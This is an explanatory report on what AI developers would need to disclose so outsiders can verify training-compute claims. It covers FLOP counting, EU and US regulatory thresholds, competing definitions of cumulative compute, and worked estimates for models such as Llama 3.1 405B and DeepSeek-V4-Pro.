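# What AI developers would have to disclose for outsiders to verify training-compute claims

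## What training compute is and who makes claims about it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers sometimes state it for a model they release, regulators use it to decide which models fall under certain rules, and researchers estimate it when developers publish nothing. For a large model the figure can exceed 10^25 operations, and almost nobody outside the company can count them. A verifier, meaning anyone who tries to check such a claim, has to rely on what the developer discloses and any other evidence the training leaves behind.

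### What happens in a training run

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small model has a few billion of them and the largest have about a trillion. Before training, the developer's software cuts text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. In the forward pass, chips run a batch of tokens through the model's layers, multiplying and adding at each layer, to predict each next token. The software then compares the predictions with the actual next tokens. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly and starts on the next batch. Thousands of chips share the work and exchange results as they go. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered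 AI, leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens over more than 100 days.

Training compute can be counted because nearly all of it is the same operation repeated. In the forward pass, each parameter is multiplied by an incoming number and the product is added to a running sum, so each parameter requires two operations per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because it calculates how the model's error depends on both the parameter and the input from the layer below. Training therefore takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. A text that passes through the model three times counts three times toward the number of training tokens.

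Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a public dataset built on the work of the research group Epoch AI, follows the usual convention of counting a multiplication joined to an addition as two FLOP. Newspapers regularly confuse FLOP, a count of operations, with FLOP/s, a chip's speed in operations per second, partly because "FLOPS" can stand for either.

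A second way to calculate training compute is to multiply chip-hours, converted to seconds, by peak throughput and utilization. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each was in use. Peak throughput is the most FLOP/s a chip can deliver in a given number format, according to its maker. Utilization is the share of peak throughput that goes into operations the model needs. It is always below 100% because chips are sometimes idle until data or results from other chips arrive.

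Our World in Data uses the hypothetical example of a laboratory that reports training on 30,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) for 45 days, or 32.4 million chip-hours. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit format common in training, so at full speed the chips could have performed about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At an assumed utilization of 40%, the training compute is about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the laboratory also reported 300 billion active parameters and 26 trillion training tokens, multiplying those two numbers together and then by six would also give about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The parameter and token counts are invented to make the estimates match, but real disclosures allow the same comparison when they are complete enough.

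### What hangs on the figure

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for using compute. It tracks capability, if imperfectly, and it tracks cost, so the rules fall on the companies with the most resources. Developers can estimate it before a model exists, and outsiders can in principle verify it without seeing proprietary information. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between capability and a single large training phase has weakened, because developers now also gain capability from synthetic data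 and from computation at the time of use. They would therefore use the threshold to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models, not to measure any particular ability.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The hypothetical laboratory's 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP would be well above the European threshold but below the American one. Until recently, few models came near the American threshold. In Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, the first estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected from the trend that about 30 models would exceed it by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. For Grok-3 and many other models, the public has only outside estimates to judge whether they are above or below a legal threshold.

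Forecasters also need the figure, to work out what is driving AI progress. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, written for Our World in Data with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, Bachler (2026) separates progress that comes from more compute from progress that comes from better know-how in designing and training models. Compute depends on chip factories, power plants and grid connections, which take years to build and which governments can restrict, while know-how has no such bottleneck. Progress could therefore slow when construction slows if most of the recent gains came from compute, but capabilities could jump with little warning if the gains came from know-how. Without compute figures for the latest models, outsiders can't tell which source contributed more.

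The growth trend available to forecasters has the same weakness. Epoch AI estimated that training compute at the frontier has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018 and attributed this to three factors: more chips per run (1.7 times a year), longer runs (1.5) and faster chips (1.4). Utilization might have added a little, but estimates existed for only 22 models and the group left it out. The three rates multiply to only about 3.6 because each comes from a somewhat different set of models, depending on which facts were known. For the models where all three factors were known, their product grew about 4.3 times a year, close to the growth rate of the compute figures. This agreement supports the trend but does little to show whether any individual compute figure is right.

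Claims about cost also depend on compute, and they vary with what the speaker includes. IBM, one of the few companies to publish such a breakdown, put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Either number could be reported as the model's training cost.

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so a Chinese developer's account of how many chips it used, and of which type, is evidence about whether these export controls work. A low figure suggests that developers can get around the controls through clever engineering, but outsiders who doubt the figure may suspect hidden chips. Trade data give that suspicion some basis. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports data pointing to $3 billion of chips smuggled to China through Malaysia. Compute figures for US models are also uncertain. Stanford HAI finds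 US models more compute-intensive than Chinese ones but adds that this finding cannot be fully substantiated for recent years, because the US developers have not reported their training compute.

The newest use is in proposals to slow AI development by agreement. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log every workload on its chips, in chip-hours, and publish what share goes to research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% of compute to 20% under an agreement to slow down. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their baseline method, but argue that further auditing could hold the error to about 6%. Anthropic has begun to publish similar information about itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of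 how the company allocates its compute and a plan to embed outside evaluators who would monitor such metrics. However, a model's training compute can't be calculated from a company's compute allocation, or the reverse, without a record of what each chip was used for.

### How much developers publish

AI companies disclose very little about the training compute of the models people argue about most. The Our World in Data article, published on December 7, 2026, asks them to publish the figure for each model, and asks governments to require it if they do not. Part of Bachler's argument is practical, since companies already have this number, while better reporting of security incidents or risk tests might take time to set up. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, adds that companies need the number anyway for their reports to regulators and could release it the same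 day.

The chart behind the argument plots notable AI models since 1950 and colors each by the source of its training-compute figure. Few of the figures were reported by developers. Most are Epoch AI's estimates, and half of the models are missing because nobody could produce even an estimate. The missing figures are mainly for frontier models. On Ritchie's timeline of leading models, none has a developer-reported figure, and nearly all of those from the past year have no figure at all. The classification is also lenient, because a model counts as reported even when a developer's figure is only one of several methods Epoch AI lists for it.

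Bachler warns that the estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more, which follows from how Epoch AI grades them. Epoch AI intends its "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the true value 90% of the time, its "likely" estimates within a factor of 10, and its "speculative" estimates within a factor of 31. An estimate for the hypothetical run on 30,000 H100s would be graded "confident". Even so, a factor of 3 either way gives a range of 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the run would be above the European threshold but could fall on either side of the American one.

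The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the fullest survey of what companies disclose, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Its most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), examined 13 companies and their flagship models as of May 2025. The companies satisfied, on average, 26% of the nine indicators that concern compute.

| Company | Compute indicators satisfied |
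|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 44% |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11% |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0% |

Even the low scores overstate how useful the disclosures are to a verifier. Nine companies named their compute provider, and only nine scored at all, so the single point that Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each earned must be for naming the provider, which is almost no help in verifying a compute claim. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in the final training run. Wan and colleagues note that opacity was greatest for the models that Epoch AI estimates used the most compute.

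DeepSeek got no credit in the index for stating its training compute, but it did disclose how long the final run took and on what hardware. It also published the size of its training data and released the model, so anyone can count the parameters. A verifier can do more with these details than with a total alone. An index that gives credit for stating the total measures openness, which overlaps with checkability but is not the same.

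It is hard to tell from the index alone whether developers are becoming more or less transparent. The average score over all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the team had replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some developers clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, reported a training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford HAI's 2026 survey found that several of the most resource-intensive models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, came without the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration that an outsider would use to work out the compute.

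Wan and colleagues suspect that companies withhold compute figures for commercial reasons, since those that spend heavily on compute may see it as an advantage over their rivals. Researchers were asking for disclosure before the current debate began. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked the whole field to report training compute, arguing that this would separate the effect of scale from that of better algorithms and give regulators a concrete measure to use.

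### Three strengths of check

If the companies relented and each published a total for training compute, forecasters would gain a great deal, but verifiers couldn't check the total without other information. One commenter under Ritchie's post also predicted that companies would count FLOP in different ways, which is a fair worry. How much verifiers can establish depends on what companies disclose along with the total, and the possible checks vary considerably in strength.

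The weakest form of verification is checking that the disclosed figures are consistent with each other. In the hypothetical run, the calculations from chips and from tokens both gave 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues list this kind of agreement between methods among the ways to verify a declared amount. It can reveal slips, confused units and careless exaggeration, but not false figures that a developer has chosen to match. If the developer halved both the reported training days and the reported tokens, the two calculations would still agree, at 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

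Corroboration is stronger because the figures have to agree with evidence that other people hold. Thirty thousand H100s must come from a supplier, sit in a building and draw tens of megawatts of power, and the developer does not control every record of that. But this evidence mostly concerns what the chips could have done. A data center that was running for those 45 days might have been training this model, training another one or answering customers' questions.

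The strongest check is to prove or measure the computation itself. A verifier can repeat parts of the training run and compare the results, check a cryptographic proof of the run, or measure the work with devices on or around the chips. The verifier then doesn't rely on the developer's description of what the chips did, but must still make assumptions about the hardware and the records. These methods also require far more from the developer than publishing a figure does.

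A developer can pass any of these checks on one run while leaving another undeclared. Erben and colleagues therefore treat verifying the declared amount and verifying that no run has gone undeclared as separate problems. A cost comparison may need only the declared amount. For a legal threshold or an agreement to slow down, an undeclared run may be the larger worry, and finding one requires an account of all the developer's chips, including those supposedly not used for training.

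## Settling what the reported figure counts

A developer that reports 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP for a model may be counting only the main phase of training, or all the computation its chips did to develop the model for release. Either can honestly be called training compute. A verifier who assumes the wrong one may find a discrepancy where none exists or overlook a real one, so the developer first has to disclose what the figure covers.

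Three definitions have been published. The one with legal weight is in annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interprets the AI Act's measure, cumulative training compute. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. The second is from Erben and colleagues, whose study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) was one of the inputs to the guidelines, although the Commission departed from it in places. The third is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an association of leading AI developers.

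### The disputed items

Pre-training is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, which has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning needs compute to generate the answers as well as to update the parameters.

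Training stages after pre-training used to add very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, they estimate that these stages took about 20% of the total. A figure for pre-training alone would therefore be nearly complete for Llama 3 405B but about a fifth too low for DeepSeek-R1.

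Developers can also use other models to build a new one. Synthetic data is training text that a model generated. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", either by training on text the teacher generated or by matching the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Developers also merge models, for example by averaging the parameters of several versions.

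Some of the chips' work, such as failed runs and recomputation, isn't reflected in the final model. In recomputation, the software saves memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and calculating them again during the backward pass. If it repeats the entire forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six.

In the table below, "in" means the item belongs in the total. "General rule" means the Commission has no specific rule for the item, but the item falls under its broad principle that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

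| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | In | In | In |
| Fine-tuning | In | In | In, by implication |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | In | In | In, by implication |
| Reinforcement learning: writing the text | In (general rule) | In | No rule |
| Synthetic data, not public | In, with discarded samples | Out | No rule |
| Synthetic data, public | Out | Out | No rule |
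| Failed or discarded runs | Out | Out | Out |
| Distillation: training the teacher | Out | Out | No rule |
| Distillation: running the teacher | In (general rule) | In for probabilities, out for reusable text | No rule |
| Reward model: training | Out | Out, if it stays fixed | No rule |
| Reward model: scoring | In (general rule) | In | No rule |
| Merged models | Sum of the training behind the weights | Shared base once, plus each model's own training | Sum, if trained together afterwards |
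| Recomputation | Out | Out of the parameter-based formula | Out |
| Number format | All operations equal | All operations equal | All operations equal |

The definitions exclude failed runs, for slightly different reasons. The European Commission excludes compute that improved the model only through lessons people learned from it. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches because the final model contains no information from them. Under either definition, a failed run counts if the developer starts the next attempt from its weights (the learned parameter values), so developers have to explain what they mean by "failed".

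They also agree that an operation counts once whatever its number format, even though chips work faster on shorter numbers, often twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues suggest, however, that the usual six operations per parameter per token could fall to 0.16 for experimental models whose parameters take up only about one bit each. They get 0.16 by dividing six by a ratio of energy use, so it reflects energy saved rather than the number of operations. A developer who adopted it would report a figure almost forty times lower than one who counted every operation equally.

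The counting rules differ more when a developer merges models. Suppose a developer builds one mixture-of-experts model from ten models, each trained independently with 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rule on reused weights gives a total of 10^26 FLOP. The Forum's rule gives the same total if the developer then trains the parts together, but otherwise treats them as separate models. Erben and colleagues add up the separate training in ordinary merges, but here they would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because combining existing models, they argue, does not necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way and say that regulators may have to reconsider if that happens.

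Even within the Commission's guidelines, "training compute" has two meanings, so one model can have two correct figures. A provider counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates when deciding whether a model is general-purpose, for which the indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP. It counts cumulative compute when deciding whether the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

### Whether writing the data is part of training

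The European Commission counts the forward passes used to generate private synthetic data, while the study it commissioned reaches the opposite conclusion. The Commission's count includes data the developer threw away. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and all 100 count because the developer needed them to find the 10. Synthetic data that anyone can download is exempt, since a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Failed experiments in generating data are also exempt if the developer discards the results.

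Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data and count only the compute used to train on it. They argue that a finished dataset, like text written by people, can serve any number of models. They also want to avoid an artificial distinction between companies that generate data themselves and companies that buy it, and they doubt that an auditor could identify the synthetic text in a dataset or guess which model wrote it. They acknowledge, against their own position, that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that cumulative compute includes. The recital is a strong reason for the Commission's decision.

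The JRC version is much easier for a verifier to check. The number of training tokens already includes any synthetic text the developer kept, and discarded samples don't count. Under the Commission's rule, discarded samples can account for most of the compute used to generate the data, but a verifier can learn how many there were only from the developer's logs, not from the finished dataset. If the developer bought the data privately from another company, it may not have those logs or know the figure.

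But the easier rule also leaves out more of the compute that contributed to the model's performance. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* criticizes existing compute metrics for missing synthetic data, distillation and reward models, all of which affect performance. A developer could use a lot of compute to generate and filter data, train a modest model on the result, and report a low figure without breaking the JRC rule. The practical solution is for the developer to report the compute used for generation separately. Readers can then add it or leave it out, and they can check the figure even if they disagree about whether generation should count.

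### The JRC test on reinforcement learning and distillation

Erben and colleagues offer a test for techniques that aren't on any list. Computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state. The second condition separates work that is useful only to that model, at that point in its training, from work that another developer could reuse.

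Their clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. For each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP, so a count of parameter updates alone would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The positions came from the program's own play at its current strength and would have been much less useful to a different program, so under the second question the search counts as training compute.

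Reinforcement learning for language models works similarly. Writing a response doesn't update any parameter, so the answer to the first question is no. But the response depends on what the model has learned so far, and the next update depends on the response, so writing it counts under the second question. Scoring by a reward model counts for the same reason. Training the reward model doesn't count, provided the reward model stays fixed while the main model learns. If two models improve each other as they train, the JRC study counts the training of both, while the Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models without requiring that they stay fixed.

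The boundary becomes uncertain when the model writes its answers in advance. Erben and colleagues calculate the compute for the preference tuning of Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. In this process, the model and several others answer a set of prompts once, another model grades the answers, and the training software then uses pairs of better and worse ones. Erben and colleagues treat the stored answers as reusable data and leave out the compute used to write them, although the model being trained wrote some of them. They count the compute for the updates and for calculating the probabilities that the starting version of the model assigns to the answers. The total is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's pre-training compute.

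The choice hardly affects the total in that case, but it could in a larger one. Suppose one laboratory updates its model after every small batch of answers, while another stores a month's worth before training on them. The first has to count the compute used to generate the answers, but the second can argue that it has made a dataset and need not count it. The test does not specify how often the model must change between batches. The two laboratories could also count rejected answers differently under EU rules, because the JRC guidance excludes outputs that never enter an update, whereas the Commission's example of the 100 samples points toward including them.

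Whether the teacher's compute counts depends on the kind of distillation. If the teacher writes reusable text for the student, the text is synthetic data, and the JRC study leaves out the compute used to write it. If the student writes and the teacher grades each attempt, the teacher's work depends on the student's current state and clearly counts. The intermediate case is a teacher that assigns probabilities to a fixed text. The study includes this compute, but it is hard to see how it passes the test, because the probabilities depend on the teacher and the text, so a developer could store them and use them for another student. Erben and colleagues concede that distillation needs further work. Until that work is done, a developer should say which kind of distillation it used.

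### One run under three definitions

A hypothetical run illustrates the differences. A laboratory trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens, then fine-tunes it on another 100 billion. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 1 trillion tokens, a reward model of the same size scores them all, and the laboratory trains the model on all of them. An older in-house model with 400 billion active parameters, acting as the teacher, supplies probabilities for 1 trillion of the pre-training tokens. The older model also generated 2.5 trillion tokens of private synthetic data. The laboratory kept 0.5 trillion of these, which are included in the 12 trillion.

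Writing or scoring text needs only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per active parameter per token rather than the six that training takes. Pre-training takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13, or 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing the synthetic data takes 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^12, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The other entries follow the same way. Amounts in the table are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Item (all inputs invented) | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum, training operations only |
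|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.20 | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning: writing the text | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| Reward model: scoring | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.80 | 0.80 | – |
| Writing the synthetic data | 2.00 | – | – |
| **Total** | **11.06** | **9.06** | **7.86** |

The highest total is about 40% above the lowest, and only the Commission's definition puts the model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the laboratory published all 2.5 trillion synthetic tokens, the Commission's total would fall to 9.06 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, even though the model itself would be unchanged.

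The Forum's total is the least certain of the three because its guidance has no rule for the last four items. The table shows the total for a developer that leaves them out, but another developer could include them all and report 11.06. The Forum excludes recomputation on the grounds that it does not make the model more capable. Synthetic data does make the model more capable, so by the same reasoning it arguably belongs in the total.

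Permitted omissions widen the gap further. Erben and colleagues let developers omit minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. The text generation, scoring and teacher's probabilities come to 13% of their total here, so a developer could omit all three and report 7.86 as well. The Forum accepts simplifications that change the total by less than 5%. Both allowances are separate from the Commission's 30% error margin, which covers the accuracy of an estimate.

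All of these totals leave out some of the chips' work. Suppose the laboratory also abandoned an earlier run after 3 trillion tokens (1.8 × 10^24 FLOP) and recomputed the whole forward pass throughout pre-training (2.4 × 10^24). Training the reward model took another 0.01 × 10^24, and training the teacher on 10 trillion tokens took 24 × 10^24. In all, the chips performed about 39.3 × 10^24 operations, five times the smallest total. A verifier who starts from electricity bills or chip purchases could see evidence of all these operations, and would suspect a false declaration if the developer had never said what it excluded.

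What the figure counts also matters to companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's interpretation, such a company takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the invented model, a third of the Commission's total is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but a third of the smallest total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the only published figure were the smallest total, a company planning a modification of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would wrongly conclude that it would take on those obligations.

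### Which version of the rules applies

The European Commission appears not to have changed its rules for counting compute in 2026. On May 1, 2026, the publication page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still showed the date July 18, 2025, and listed no amended text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 30, dates the guidelines to both April 28 and July 18, 2026, but these dates are probably mistakes, because the content it describes, including the 10^23 FLOP threshold, matches the 2025 text. The update also covers the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, and mentions no change to how providers count compute.

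The European Commission reserves the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines and warns that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. If a developer promises only a figure "in line with EU guidelines", the verifier has to guess which version the developer used, especially if the model comes out long after the calculation.

### What a statement of scope has to contain

The developer should first identify the exact version of the model. Many releases share one pre-trained base, and the Frontier Model Forum asks developers to report only on the best variant in a fixed period such as six months, so a published figure may belong to a different variant from the one under examination. The developer should then name the definition and its date, and give an amount for each stage. Tokens it generated need a separate count from tokens it trained on. It should also list any earlier models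 whose weights or outputs went into the training, and give at least a rough amount for the work it left out. For the invented run, a sufficient statement would be:

> Model X, release 1.0, used 1.106 × 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute under annex A.1 of the European Commission's guidelines of July 18, 2025, counting operations in all number formats equally. In units of 10^24 FLOP, this total includes 7.20 for pre-training, 0.06 for fine-tuning, 1.00 for reinforcement learning (0.60 for updates, 0.20 for writing text and 0.20 for scoring), 0.80 for computing the teacher's probabilities for 1 trillion tokens, and 2.00 for private synthetic data (2.5 trillion tokens written, 0.5 trillion kept). In the same units, it excludes 1.8 for one abandoned run, 2.4 for recomputation, 0.01 for training the reward model, and 24 for training the teacher. We used no weights from earlier models and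 no synthetic data from outside suppliers, and we know of no other omissions.

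## Estimating compute from parameters and training tokens

Once a developer has said which stages its figure covers, a verifier can recalculate each stage from the model's active parameters (N) and the training tokens (D). The parameter-based estimate of training compute (C) is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out this formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In *Estimation*, the guide to its dataset, Epoch AI prefers this kind of count to a hardware-based estimate when there is enough information to use it, because it requires no guess about utilization.

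### Where the six comes from

Nearly all of a language model's parameters are in layers that turn one list of numbers into another, with one parameter for each pair of input and output numbers. In the forward pass, each of these parameters requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition.

The backward pass works from the last layer to the first. At each layer, the software has already computed how a small change in each output would change the error. It then computes the same thing for each input, which the layer below needs, using two operations per parameter. It also computes how each parameter affects the error, by multiplying the parameter's input by the error's sensitivity to its output and adding the product to a running total for the batch. This takes another two operations per parameter. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per parameter. With the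 forward pass's two, the whole cycle takes six.

Adjusting the parameters takes a few more operations per parameter, but only once per batch. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that batches for Llama 3.1 405B grew to 16 million tokens, so the adjustment adds negligible computation per token.

Kaplan and colleagues write D as the batch size multiplied by the number of updates, so D is the number of tokens the model processed, regardless of the dataset's size.

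### Corrections for the model's design

The most important correction is to count only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and most of them are idle for any given token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, made a similar correction for Google's T5, counting only half of its parameters because each token passed through only one of the model's two halves.

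Using the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers, also requires no arithmetic, since the software only looks up a row. The table holds about 2.1 billion parameters in Llama 3.1 405B, or 0.5% of the model, and more than 6% of the parameters in the 8-billion-parameter version.

Some designs use more compute per token than their parameter count suggests. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times for each token, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) counts its compute as proportional to the number of forward runs plus twice the number of backward runs. A block with eight forward runs and four backward runs would take 16 units, compared with 3 for an ordinary block, so 6ND would underestimate the block's compute by a factor of more than five. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a more general rule of two forward operations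 per connection, under which a parameter that the model uses eight times counts eight times.

### Corrections for the type of training

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model and train the rest. When Meta added image processing to Llama 3, it trained an image encoder and new connecting layers but left the language model's parameters unchanged. A frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six, because the software still passes the error back through it but doesn't calculate how to change it. If no earlier layers are being trained either, the software doesn't need to pass the error back, and the parameter takes only two operations.

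Erben and colleagues give the formula for partly frozen models as (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D. Here "active" has to mean "being trained". A reader who took it in the mixture-of-experts sense would count four operations per token for every parameter in the idle experts.

In reinforcement learning, 6ND leaves out the forward passes that generate each token and score it with a reward model. Developers often run a third forward pass through a reference model, usually a frozen earlier copy that helps keep the trained model from drifting too far. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts two operations per parameter per token for each of these passes. If all the models are the same size, the total is 2 + 2 + 2 + 6 = 12 operations per parameter per token, twice what 6ND gives.

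### The attention term

The formula also omits attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same text. These comparisons use no parameters, and the number of operations they require per token grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a Meta coding model, derives this extra compute as 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d is the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) and L is the number of layers.

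For a model of standard shape, Kaplan and colleagues estimate the parameter count N as about 12 × L × d², where L is the number of layers and d is the width. Dividing the attention term by 6N gives S / 12d, where S is the text length in tokens, so a verifier needs only the text length and the width to estimate how much compute the formula misses. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% to the formula's estimate at 8,192 tokens and about 67% at 131,072.

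The shortcut fails for mixture-of-experts models, in which idle experts lower N but leave the attention cost as it was. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, published DeepSeek's own counts for texts of 4,096 tokens, in billions of operations per token:

| Model | Active parameters | 6N | DeepSeek's count | Difference from 6N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 126 | 155 | +23% |
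| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 222 | 250 | +13% |
| Qwen 72B | 72 billion | 432 | 394 | −9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2,430 | 2,448 | +1% |

Attention probably explains most of the excess for the two DeepSeek models, but it can't explain why the count for Qwen 72B is below 6N. Even careful counts differ in what they include, so a 10% gap between a developer's figure and 6ND is no reason for suspicion.

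### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the formula because every parameter is active and Meta published both inputs. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to Meta's stated figure of 3.8 × 10^25.

Erben and colleagues report a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula falls about 6% short. Attention accounts for the difference. They say about 95% of the training used texts of about 8,000 tokens and 5% used texts of 131,000. Weighting attention's 4% and 67% additions by those shares raises the formula's estimate by about 7%, to 4.07 × 10^25. This is probably a little high, because Meta lengthened the texts in six steps and trained only part of that 5% at full length.

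The token count is unclear. Meta used about 800 billion tokens to train the model on long texts, and one passage in its paper describes this stage as coming after the 15.6 trillion tokens rather than being included in them. On that reading, the model processed 16.4 trillion tokens and 6ND gives 4.0 × 10^25. Meta could have removed the doubt by stating whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include this stage. The difference does not matter for a legal threshold, since every estimate is well above 10^25 and well below 10^26.

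### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro under the permissive MIT license in April 2026, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pre-training tokens. The pre-training estimate, which uses active parameters, is 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

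That is 3% below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Rounding in the published inputs can't raise the estimate to the threshold, because even 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens would give 9.95 × 10^24, but including the compute for attention might. DeepSeek designed a form of attention that uses less compute for this model, but if attention added even a quarter of what it added for DeepSeek-V3, pre-training alone would pass the threshold. DeepSeek trained first on texts of 4,000 tokens and then extended them to 16,000, 64,000 and finally 1 million. To settle the matter, a verifier would need to know how many tokens DeepSeek processed at each length.

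### Which inputs an outsider can confirm

Anyone can download a model with published weights and count its parameters. Checking how many parameters are active for each token also requires knowing the model's design, which is public for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each of its 61 layers has 384 experts to choose from and one that every token uses. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters, so the experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. A token uses seven experts per layer, or about 28 billion parameters. That leaves a plausible 21 billion of the stated 49 billion active parameters for attention and everything else.

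The weight files can contain more than the main model. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3's weights total 685 billion parameters, although DeepSeek gives the model's size as 671 billion. The other 14 billion belong to a module trained to predict additional future tokens. A verifier who finds such a surplus should check for an extra module before suspecting a false declaration.

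Nobody outside the company can count the tokens. If DeepSeek had trained on 40 trillion tokens and reported 33 trillion, its model files would contain the same number of parameters, but the compute would have been 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. The weights also don't come with a record of the text lengths, which parameters were frozen, or the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning.

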